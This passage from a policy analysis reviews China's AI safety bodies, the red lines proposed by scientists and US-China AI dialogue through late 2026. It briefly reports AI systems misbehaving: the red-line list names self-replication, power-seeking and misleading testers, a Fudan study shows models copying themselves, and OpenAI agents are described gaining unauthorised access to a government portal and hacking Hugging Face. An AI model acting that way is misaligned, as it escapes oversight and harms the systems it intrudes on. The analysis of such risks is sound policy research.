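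The American institute, CAISI, is not a very stable model to copy. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. Two months later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while the government implemented the executive order.

Some of the people Graylin spoke to blamed American chip controls for weak safety work, arguing that laboratories short of computing power will skimp on it. A shortage could explain why a company runs fewer tests, but hiring people doesn't require advanced chips, so it doesn't explain why CnAISDA has no staff of its own.

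### A working group for safety standards

In March 2026, TC260 set up an AI safety working group, WG9, chaired by Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab. Previously, a group on emerging technologies had handled AI alongside subjects such as quantum computing.

His four vice-chairs come from organisations that test systems or respond to attacks on them:

- Zhang Zhen is from CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team.
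- Wei Kai is from CAICT.
- Sheng Xiaobao is from the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security.
- Hou Yuanwei is from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

At the first meeting, on March 31, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring mutual international recognition of evaluation results. With mutual recognition, a regulator in one country would accept a test that an approved laboratory had run in another. The two countries would first have to agree on what to test, how to test it and who was qualified to do it. Reaching that agreement would require much of the technical exchange that engagement advocates want, without a treaty on limits.

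Mutual recognition would also make it easier for Chinese companies to sell their models abroad, because foreign regulators would accept Chinese test results, and it would give Chinese methods more standing. A government that cared only about markets and influence might make the same proposal.

The group has been busy. Its second plenary meeting of the year, in May, drew over 350 representatives from more than 200 organisations to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). In April TC260 had published its six priorities for the year:

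- grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's safety practices are
- chatbots that imitate people
- AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own
- guardrails
- data protection

None of these mentions biological weapons or loss of control, though work on agents could be relevant to the latter. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the planned agent standards include testing and the security of systems in which several agents work together. Concordia AI expected the group to revise TC260's January 2025 list of planned standards, which predates the current AI Safety Governance Framework. The revised list should show whether the committee plans to write standards for the catastrophic risks that the framework names.

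### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang proposed an international AI organisation at the July 2025 conference but gave few details. That autumn, Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders as a place to coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) became a formal body within a year of being proposed, when 29 countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). It will be based in Shanghai and is independent of the United Nations, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia (Caixin Global, 2026), but no major Western democracy.

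China's legislature has since ratified the agreement, and the number of founding members has risen to 38. Both facts come from *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026), a blogger's account of a Foreign Ministry briefing. The ministry's spokesman said China would now work on getting the organisation running, which suggests that it was not yet doing much in November.

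WAICO's published aims do not mention catastrophic risk. The organisation is supposed to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary by the RCC, a group of communications agencies from former Soviet states, lists wider access to AI alongside safety and ethics. When Xi announced WAICO, he also offered 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with Southeast Asia and the African Union. Graylin classes WAICO as an infrastructure and skills initiative. Several people he met in Shanghai supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors, but the idea was to link it to the UN.

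WAICO is useful to Beijing whether or not China's leaders fear AI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, describes it as a bid to compete with the US over governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She wants a wider range of countries to join before she believes it is gaining traction. Guterres was more supportive and told the conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Both could be right, since helping poorer countries use AI is a reasonable goal, but it is a different goal from preventing a catastrophe. WAICO also cannot settle anything between Washington and Beijing without the US as a member.

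### Are these bodies meant for foreigners?

Sceptics can object that China created these institutions mainly for foreign audiences, and this is largely true of CnAISDA. It launched in Paris with a retired diplomat as its spokesperson, and as of October 2025 its website was only in English. In a July 2026 statement, it described itself as "representing China" in exchanges with foreign safety institutes. The objection also applies almost by definition to WAICO, which is an international organisation.

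The argument that China's AI safety bodies exist for show is weaker against the TC260 group. A government that wanted only to impress foreigners would gain little by giving its public security ministry's research institute a seat on a technical committee whose output will mostly be standards that Chinese companies have to read. AI Frontiers also lists two of the five people who run the group, Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai, among the leaders of CnAISDA, the network said to exist for show.

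Some of the work may also be reaching TC260. At CnAISDA's 2026 workshop, a researcher from Shanghai AI Lab presented a model for grading how mature a developer's safety practices are. Maturity assessment is one of TC260's priorities, but it is unknown whether the committee will use this model.

The usual reply to sceptics is that Chinese policy often begins in standards bodies, so a committee without legal powers can matter a great deal later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) made this argument about TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. The rules on labelling AI-generated content followed roughly this path.

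The precedent is only partly reassuring. Labelling helped the government control information, which it already wanted to do, whereas deception and biological weapons dropped out of the draft national testing standard. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the CAC's reliance on standards differently. It argues that the CAC has been in no hurry to issue new binding rules and uses TC260 to maintain its influence. If so, standards might substitute for regulation for some time.

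Geopolitechs also predicted that the new world organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That had not happened by July 2026, when CnAISDA was still hosting foreign researchers and promising more exchanges with their institutes.

### Verdict: partly fulfilled

China has partly fulfilled the prediction that it would create a counterpart to the Western safety institutes. It has a body with that title, and several of the body's members can test advanced models. But it has no evaluator with its own staff, independence from developers and assured access to models before release. Chinese officials seem to agree that the work is unfinished. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was still calling for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to control AI risks in September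 2026, more than two years after the Third Plenum set its goal.

The narrower forecasts did better. Sheehan was right that China would not simply copy the British and American structures. Elmgren and Guest identified the right institutions in 2024. Four of their five suggested partners belong to organisations that later founded CnAISDA, and the fifth was TC260. Their advice has been less successful as a guide to cooperation. Asia Society reports that American officials have not engaged seriously with China's safety community, and the US put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist in 2025.

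Singer and colleagues said that CnAISDA could "eventually" lead to state monitoring of catastrophic risks. This prediction can't be tested yet because they set no deadline. The version with a deadline required a government body with legal powers to publish dangerous-capability results for three Chinese models by December 1, 2026. It has not been fulfilled, because CAICT's results are anonymous and cover too little, and Shanghai AI Lab is not a regulator.

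CnAISDA and WAICO are weak evidence of whether China wants real partnership or status, because a government with either motive would have wanted both institutions. The standards group is somewhat better evidence, since it involves domestic agencies in detailed work that gets little attention abroad. But those agencies also have ordinary reasons to want secure software and compliant chatbots, and the group's first priorities fit those reasons at least as well as they fit a fear of catastrophe. This evidence should make someone who started at even odds only slightly more confident that Beijing would reduce catastrophic risks at home, and no more confident that it would accept joint limits with Washington.

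## Has Beijing committed itself to red lines?

Testing a model for dangerous abilities restricts its development or use only if someone has decided beforehand which results are unacceptable. A red line is one such decision, a party's commitment never to allow a particular use or behaviour of AI.

People who say that China has accepted red lines may mean that Chinese scientists signed a list, that Xi gave a speech, that China joined a declaration with dozens of other countries, or that it made a commitment to the US. The most specific red lines come from the scientists, who cannot commit the state. The only red line that Beijing and Washington have both published concerns nuclear weapons.

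### The scientists' list

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings at which senior Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Andrew Yao and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- unduly increase its own power and influence
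- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines

The other four items depend on the last, because a model that could hide its abilities from testers would pass every test. The scientists also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. The dialogues returned to China in July 2025, and participants in Shanghai asked for red lines whose observance other countries could verify. Later that year, more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state urged the United Nations to set binding thresholds, as Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*.

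An experiment at Fudan University in Shanghai showed that a list like this can leave it unclear whether a red line has been crossed. In December 2024 Pan Xudong and colleagues reported that an open-weight model from Alibaba had made a working copy of itself in 90 percent of trials, and one from Meta had done so in 50 percent. They concluded that AI had crossed the self-replication red line. But they had given the models tools and told them to replicate, so a sceptic could answer that humans had approved the copying and no line was crossed. Nobody had the authority to settle the question, and Alibaba's model stayed available for download.

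Beijing let the scientists meet in China, and some of them advise officials, but it may have tolerated their statement without intending to act on it.

### Xi on human control

Xi's most important public statement on the subject is his July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Before then, outsiders had seen only summaries of his fullest remarks on AI, made at Politburo study sessions. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, says the speech contains his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had used the term in January, but about future technologies in general.

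Xi also distinguished "inherent and secondary" risks and spoke of the need for early warning. Arcesati thinks the distinction might mean he worries about flaws in how models are designed, as well as about how people use them. Lu was struck by how prominently Xi discussed safety, since Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end of a speech or mention it only briefly.

It is harder to say what Xi wants to control. Arcesati points out that "controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal ran an essay that, by her reading, broadened human control to include preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. She doubts the speech shows that China's leaders are worried about alignment as AI safety researchers use the word, meaning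 whether a system's goals match what people intend. Lu suggests that Beijing has more reason to show foreign audiences it shares their concerns as Chinese models approach the frontier, and she leaves open whether the change is opportunistic.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 already included the principle of keeping AI under human control at all times. Xi repeated the principle to Trump in Washington in September 2026, according to Foreign Minister Wang Yi's account in Wen Wei Po's *王毅談習近平主席對美國進行國事訪問* (2026). A month later, Wang repeated it to American visitors and added that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

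Three years of consistency have some value, because lower-level officials take guidance from phrases like this. But the principle doesn't identify any system that China would refuse to build. Someone would first have to define what losing control means and what a developer must do when a test detects it. Xi did call for new AI laws and emergency response mechanisms, according to Kendra Schaefer in the same forum. He also recommitted China to open-source AI, which complicates any red line about dangerous abilities, since nobody can recall an open model after its release.

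### What China has signed

Governments have produced joint texts at the AI summits that began at Bletchley and at separate conferences on the military use of AI. China and the US have each signed some of these texts but not others.

| Meeting | Subject | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Frontier AI risks | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Severe risks and thresholds | Did not sign | Signed |
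| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, benefits and trustworthy AI | Signed | Signed |
| The Hague, February 2023 | Military AI, general call to action | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Military AI, more detailed blueprint | Did not sign | Signed |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Military AI, principles | Did not sign | Did not sign |

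At Bletchley the signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that problems of control could be one cause. They agreed to study the risks together and to keep talking, but they did not agree to prohibit anything.

The ministers' statement from Seoul six months later came much closer to the scientists' list. Its signatories recognised that severe risks could come from models able to evade human oversight, including by deceiving people or replicating without human approval. They also planned to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement, which matched what advocates wanted better than any other summit text. Beijing may have disliked the thresholds or been unwilling to join a process that the US and its allies had largely shaped.

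China's signatures in Paris and New Delhi are weaker evidence of commitment. By then the hosts had shifted the summits' focus from catastrophic risk to access and economic benefit, and signing did not require China to change what it was doing.

When China doesn't sign a statement at a military conference, that doesn't necessarily mean it rejects the content. The Seoul blueprint of September 2024 included the principle that humans should keep control of the use of nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse the blueprint, but two months later Xi affirmed almost the same principle with Biden. Beijing evidently could accept the principle, and may have preferred to grant it directly to Washington, where it would get more credit. At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. China did not, but this is less remarkable because the US did not either.

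China's earlier position on autonomous weapons also gives reason for caution. In 2018, Chinese diplomats told UN talks in Geneva that they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. China's definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would have applied to almost no real systems.

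### The nuclear statement of November 2024

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said, in looser terms, that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included the nuclear statement in their published accounts of the meeting, which makes it the clearest red line on AI that China has agreed to with another state.

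The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still watch for incoming missiles, judge whether an alarm was real and recommend targets. A leader with ten minutes to respond and only the system's assessment to rely on would still formally be making the decision. The Biden administration had already gone further in its 2022 nuclear review, where it promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing the president's decision, as well as to carrying it out.

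It also has no definition of human control, no office responsible for carrying it out and no means of verification, which would be difficult even with goodwill on both sides. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show what software runs in a command bunker, and computers that support human decisions could later be used to replace them. Inspectors would need access to some of each country's most secret systems.

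Compliance therefore depends on self-interest. That is probably enough here, because both governments already favoured the policy and the Party is especially unlikely to give up control of its weapons. For the same reasons, China conceded very little by making the promise.

Chinese scholars have suggested ways to build on the understanding. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua would add detailed frameworks for assessing and controlling risk and extend it to Russia, Britain and France, according to Concordia AI's May 2026 summary of his proposals. Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin had an opportunity to include Russia on November 19, 2026, when they met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but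 did not mention AI or human control.

That omission may have little to do with AI. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the three leaders made no arms-control commitments and set no date for the dialogue. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Still, repeating a sentence that Xi had already approved would have been one of the easiest additions to the declaration.

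### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met separately in Shenzhen that same day and, by the American account, agreed on a rule for military AI in general. The reported agreement seemed to prove wrong some sceptics who had expected nuclear weapons to remain a unique case.

That account comes from Treasury Secretary Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the agreement was a major achievement of the trip. Lawder and Chiacu quote him giving two versions of it: that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

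The first rule would apply even to a drone choosing between two vehicles, while the second would let the drone choose as long as a person had ordered the operation it was part of. Armies already work that way. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word the two governments used in Lima, because it would cover an officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute.

The Chinese readout does not confirm either version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This statement covers AI in general, does not mention military decisions, and is presented as Xi's own view. The readout does report that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship, but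 it reports no agreement on AI.

Wang Yi didn't mention one either when he briefed reporters that day. According to Xinhua's official report of the briefing, *中方如何评价中俄美元首会晤，王毅回应* (2026), he summarised the meeting with Trump in one sentence about strategic guidance for the relationship. He mentioned AI only as a subject of the Asia-Pacific summit that had brought the leaders to Shenzhen, and discussed it in terms of jobs, public services and growth.

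Beijing has announced AI agreements with Washington before. In September both governments announced an incident channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their texts side by side, and they match almost word for word, except that the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons also appeared in both countries' accounts. If officials had negotiated a text on military AI for Shenzhen, both governments would probably have announced it too.

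Most likely, Xi repeated his usual line about human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent gave the exchange a more definite military meaning than it had. Bessent had a reason to do so, since Renshaw and Hunnicutt describe a trip with few tangible results. A private understanding is also possible, since China's military may not want its rules discussed in public and nothing in the Chinese account contradicts Bessent's. But China could easily abandon a promise it won't acknowledge, because breaking it would cause no embarrassment.

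Beijing could clear this up quickly by agreeing to include a sentence on military AI in the action plan that Trump and Xi agreed to draw up. The two are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Dangerous abilities in civilian models

Above all, advocates wanted limits on ordinary commercial and research models that could escape control, copy themselves or help someone commit mass murder. No published commitment by the Chinese state rules out any such model.

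Beijing has named loss of control as a danger, in the Bletchley text and in Xi's speech, but has gone no further. It has gone less far on self-replication, having declined the one summit statement that described it. It has gone slightly further on weapons and cyberattacks. Trump and Xi agreed in September to guard jointly against the misuse of AI, according to Wang's account in Wen Wei Po. But the passage doesn't specify which abilities are too dangerous, or require either government to act when a company's model has them.

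China does have older treaty obligations that apply whether or not people use AI. As a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, it must prevent anyone on its territory from developing biological weapons. The convention doesn't clearly cover the case that most worries AI researchers, in which a company releases a model that could help someone abroad develop such weapons.

The US has not accepted red lines on civilian models either. When the two presidents agreed in May to start an AI dialogue, Bessent said its aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Concordia AI. That would restrict terrorists and criminals more than it would American laboratories. After Shenzhen he argued that those laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Both governments would have to agree to a mutual limit, so Beijing is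 not solely to blame for the lack of one.

Beijing could act without Washington, though, as it has on nuclear weapons. On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, China pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has repeated the pledge since without requiring the US to match it. It could similarly declare, without any negotiation, that no Chinese developer may release a model able to replicate on its own, but it has not done so.

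### Verdicts

The table scores each kind of statement on whether it contains the red lines that advocates hoped for.

| Level | Furthest point reached | Covers dangerous civilian models? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' statements | Five red lines, March 2024 | Yes, specifically | Fulfilled |
| Leaders' speeches | Xi names loss of control, July 2026 | In general terms, without a limit | Partly fulfilled |
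| Multilateral declarations | Bletchley, November 2023 | Names the risks, without a limit | Not fulfilled |
| Bilateral undertakings | Nuclear statement, November 2024 | No | Partly fulfilled |

The great powers have not agreed on the red lines in Tse's plan, though a little over a year is a short time to reach such an agreement. Sheehan's judgement that binding agreements were a long shot has held up. So has MacCarthy and Schonander's view that red lines were too much to expect from the next phase of talks, although if China confirmed Bessent's account, that would be a partial exception.

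Little of this evidence helps show whether Beijing is worried about AI or only wants to appear worried. In either case, it would let its scientists sign statements and would promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. Xi's speech is slightly better evidence for the thesis, because officials at home were also listening and he named a danger he could have left out. The lack of civilian red lines is weak evidence against the version of the thesis in which China accepts mutual limits, since even a sincere government might wait for an American offer. It is stronger evidence against the claim that Beijing is already committed to such limits and needs only a partner, because a committed government could have made the first promise by itself.

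## How has Beijing responded to US proposals for talks?

American officials have made China several offers since 2023. Those on public record were all offers to talk or exchange information, and none included a request that Beijing limit what its own companies build. China eventually accepted every offer, though it was slow to accept the first. The meetings were also often slow to follow, and Washington caused a good part of the delay.

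### Geneva, May 2024

The Biden administration made the first approach, and Beijing was initially unreceptive. Julian Gewirtz told ChinaTalk that Chinese officials were unhappy about American export controls and didn't want to discuss AI safety while competition was intensifying. Biden and Xi eventually discussed the subject, as did Jake Sullivan and Foreign Minister Wang Yi. Gewirtz leaves open whether American persistence or persuasion changed Beijing's position. He thinks Chinese officials noticed that the world was looking to the two strongest powers for leadership and saw little downside in taking part, reasons that have little to do with fear of AI.

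The two governments met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and brought officials who specialised in AI safety and critical technologies. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Singer and McGuire both describe two different conversations, one about extreme risks and the other about export controls.

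Diplomats did the talking, but the CAC, the industry ministry, the science ministry and China's economic planning agency also took part in supporting roles. The talks therefore involved some of the agencies that would have to carry out any safety measures.

The two sides issued separate accounts and no joint statement. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and called the discussion "candid and constructive"; "candid" usually means that people disagreed. In its account, China objected to American restrictions on its AI sector and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, an idea Washington did not endorse. Both governments said they wanted to keep talking.

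Beijing may have chosen the delegation it did because it cared more about holding a meeting than about its content. It may also have had no technical position to present. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that in September 2025, well over a year after the meeting, he asked people involved in drafting the AI Safety Governance Framework what its new passages on misuse and loss of control meant. They said these issues were on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about them.

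### The second round that did not happen

Sullivan visited China from August 27 to 29, 2024, and met Xi and Wang. The Chinese readout said Wang and Sullivan had agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. The American readout mentioned only a discussion with Xi about carrying out existing commitments on AI safety, though Sullivan told reporters he was working towards another round.

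China agreed to this second round without getting the chips its diplomats had asked for. Singer notes that the US rejected any trade of chips for safety commitments that year. Beijing's willingness to return is some evidence that chips were not its only reason to talk. But the agreement to meet at "an appropriate time" set no date and committed neither side to anything.

Biden had less than five months left in office. He and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in November, but the second round of talks never took place. The Trump administration then dropped the subject. Vice President JD Vance and other officials openly mocked AI safety, and Gewirtz says that the United States "didn't even want" a dialogue. According to Geopolitechs, American and Chinese officials still negotiated over AI, but mainly about chips and computing power.

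About 28 months passed between Geneva and the next official session. For roughly 15 of them, Beijing had no American proposal to answer.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Washington changed its mind because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose ability to find software flaws made the danger look immediate. Anthropic began briefing officials on it in April 2026. Gewirtz says the administration realised that such capabilities already existed and left the United States vulnerable. Treasury Secretary Bessent warned that AI could help criminals attack American banks on a large scale, which may help explain why the Treasury came to lead the talks with China.

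The effect on Beijing is harder to judge. Sheehan heard conflicting reports from people who deal with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy. Some officials played Mythos down as another cyber problem of the kind they had handled for years, while others seemed shaken and wanted to talk. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that if Chinese developers were nine months behind, they would have a model like Mythos in nine months, and criminals in China could then misuse it too. Willingness to talk after Mythos could reflect worry or a wish to find out what the Americans could now do.

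Trump travelled to Beijing in mid-May. Sheehan suspected the Americans had raised AI safety, but the Chinese were the first to announce the outcome. When a reporter asked about AI on May 19, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, but he gave no date or topics. His remarks, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), cover development, governance and "the progress of human civilization", but not risk or safety.

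The White House issued no matching statement at the time, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Trump and Bessent confirmed the talks only in television interviews. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices. Trump was more doubtful, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to propose them to a competitor: "It does not really work that way too much."

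Bessent had said talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. Neither government has explained the wait, so it would be unfair to blame Beijing alone.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

On September 8, three US agencies formally accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. The agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation groundless, but its negotiators still attended the first session in New York twelve days later. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes both the dispute and the meeting.

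Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic relations with the US, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters on September 20. AI was one subject in the eighth round of trade talks. Both delegation leaders were more senior than the officials in Geneva, but neither specialized in AI, and public accounts do not mention any technical experts.

Bessent told reporters that the US had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. A day later he told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a hotline or "incident line", according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). He expected senior officials to discuss risks and communication again in Shenzhen in about two months.

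China's commerce ministry said much less. Its spokesman listed tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council, then added that the two sides had "held their first dialogue on AI" under the trade mechanism. Global Times reported nothing from him about what they had discussed, and he did not mention an incident line. But the state-run China Daily put the AI dialogue in the headline of its report on the trade talks, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

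The result may have been thin because the negotiators had little time. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from the state-media account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November.

Xi arrived in Washington on September 23 for a three-day state visit. The two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The agreement is the seventh item in China's list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Chinese text gives the date of the next exchange as "in November 2026", while the American version, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, gives it as "by November 2026".

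This time both governments published the commitment, which makes September the high point of the record so far. But US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The agreement was one of several modest steps to steady the relationship, including a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, interpreted the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

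### The incident channel

The incident channel is meant to let either government quickly warn the other about a serious AI incident. Some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". The two governments have agreed to set it up, but neither has announced that it is working.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing could easily have mistaken the intrusion for American espionage. A prompt message from Washington through such a channel, explaining that a company's system had misbehaved and that the company was shutting it down, might have prevented retaliation. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the dialogue should help "prevent a misunderstanding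 between our two systems".

Before that message arrived, OpenAI would have to notice the intrusion and tell the US government. An American official would have to decide that it was serious enough to report, and know whom to call in Beijing. Someone there would have to answer and have enough authority to stop colleagues from retaliating. The two governments have not publicly settled any of these steps.

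The two governments haven't said who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* pointed out two days before the Shenzhen summit. The negotiators came from trade and finance and are unlikely to be the ones handling a cyberattack. China's national cybersecurity emergency team would be a natural choice, but Beijing has not named it or anyone else.

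The reporting threshold is just as unclear. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted in September that nobody knew which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. Bessent has spoken of incidents that threaten national security and, more loosely, of "serious incidents". Yuyuan Tantian emphasised models that escape or that people can no longer control. In July some 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. That would count as a loss of control, but a government might argue that an attack on a private company did not threaten national security. It would have a motive to do so, because reporting the attack would show a rival what the agents could do.

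Neither government's text requires anyone to report an incident or respond to a report. Yuyuan Tantian warned that the mechanism could not remain a verbal promise, and it wanted the November talks to agree on deadlines, what information to share, and what to do if a side fails to report. These terms are stricter than any that American officials have proposed in public. They would also suit Beijing, because the best-known incidents of 2026 involved American models, so a duty to report would at first fall mostly on Washington.

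Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first US–China mechanism designed for an AI crisis. He proposed giving it named contacts, a scale for classifying incidents and emergency procedures. He argued that the two governments need only recognise that they share vulnerabilities, and do not have to trust each other first. This is probably the best argument for the channel, because a government can want to avoid an accidental conflict even if it does not intend to slow down its own AI companies.

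The precedents are not encouraging. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks the channel could easily be set up but doubts the two sides would use it effectively. He also points out that the plan leaves out private companies, which will usually be the first to know when something goes wrong.

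### Shenzhen and the missing session

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the November talks to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command. The proposed exchange on testing is close to what Singer and Sheehan had recommended, and was the most technical request an American official had made of China in public since Geneva.

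China's priorities differed from those on Bessent's agenda. The table compares his agenda with Yuyuan Tantian's list from early October and with what Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, according to Xinhua's readout.

| Topic | Bessent, before the summit | Yuyuan Tantian, before the summit | Chinese readout of the summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Yes | No | No |
| Human control | Yes | Only as a question of what counts as serious loss of control | Yes |
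| Shared definitions and grades of risk | No | Yes | No |
| Incident channel | Yes | Yes, with deadlines and consequences | No |
| A voice for other countries | No | Yes | No |

The readout might omit pre-release testing simply because it gives AI only one sentence. But Yuyuan Tantian's longer list also omits it, which makes an accident less likely. Beijing could have reasons to avoid the topic other than indifference to safety. For example, an exchange would expose the gap in testing that Sheehan described. The omission of the incident channel is stranger, because China had already agreed to it in writing.

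The American accounts contain more detail, but they are also vague. Bessent announced an understanding on military AI that China has not confirmed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" but does not list any. It adds that Trump said he and Xi were both strongly interested in superintelligence but had not discussed its definition. Before the May summit, Gewirtz predicted that the leaders would essentially say "AI matters, we both agree" and leave the details to other people.

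US and Chinese officials were supposed to hold a separate session of the AI dialogue in November, but neither government appears to have published an account of one. On November 24, five days after the summit, a photo caption in Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. The caption accompanied a commentary by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Officials may have held the session as part of the summit, as the commerce ministry had held the first one as part of trade talks. They may also have met quietly in Shenzhen or missed the November date.

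The December G20 summit in Miami will be Trump and Xi's fourth meeting of the year. Lawder and Chiacu write that the two leaders will probably have to deal with cuts to import duties and the future of the tariff truce. Neither government has announced anything about AI for the summit. The action plan the leaders promised in Shenzhen could include AI, but the readout does not link the two.

### A harder test: new chip restrictions

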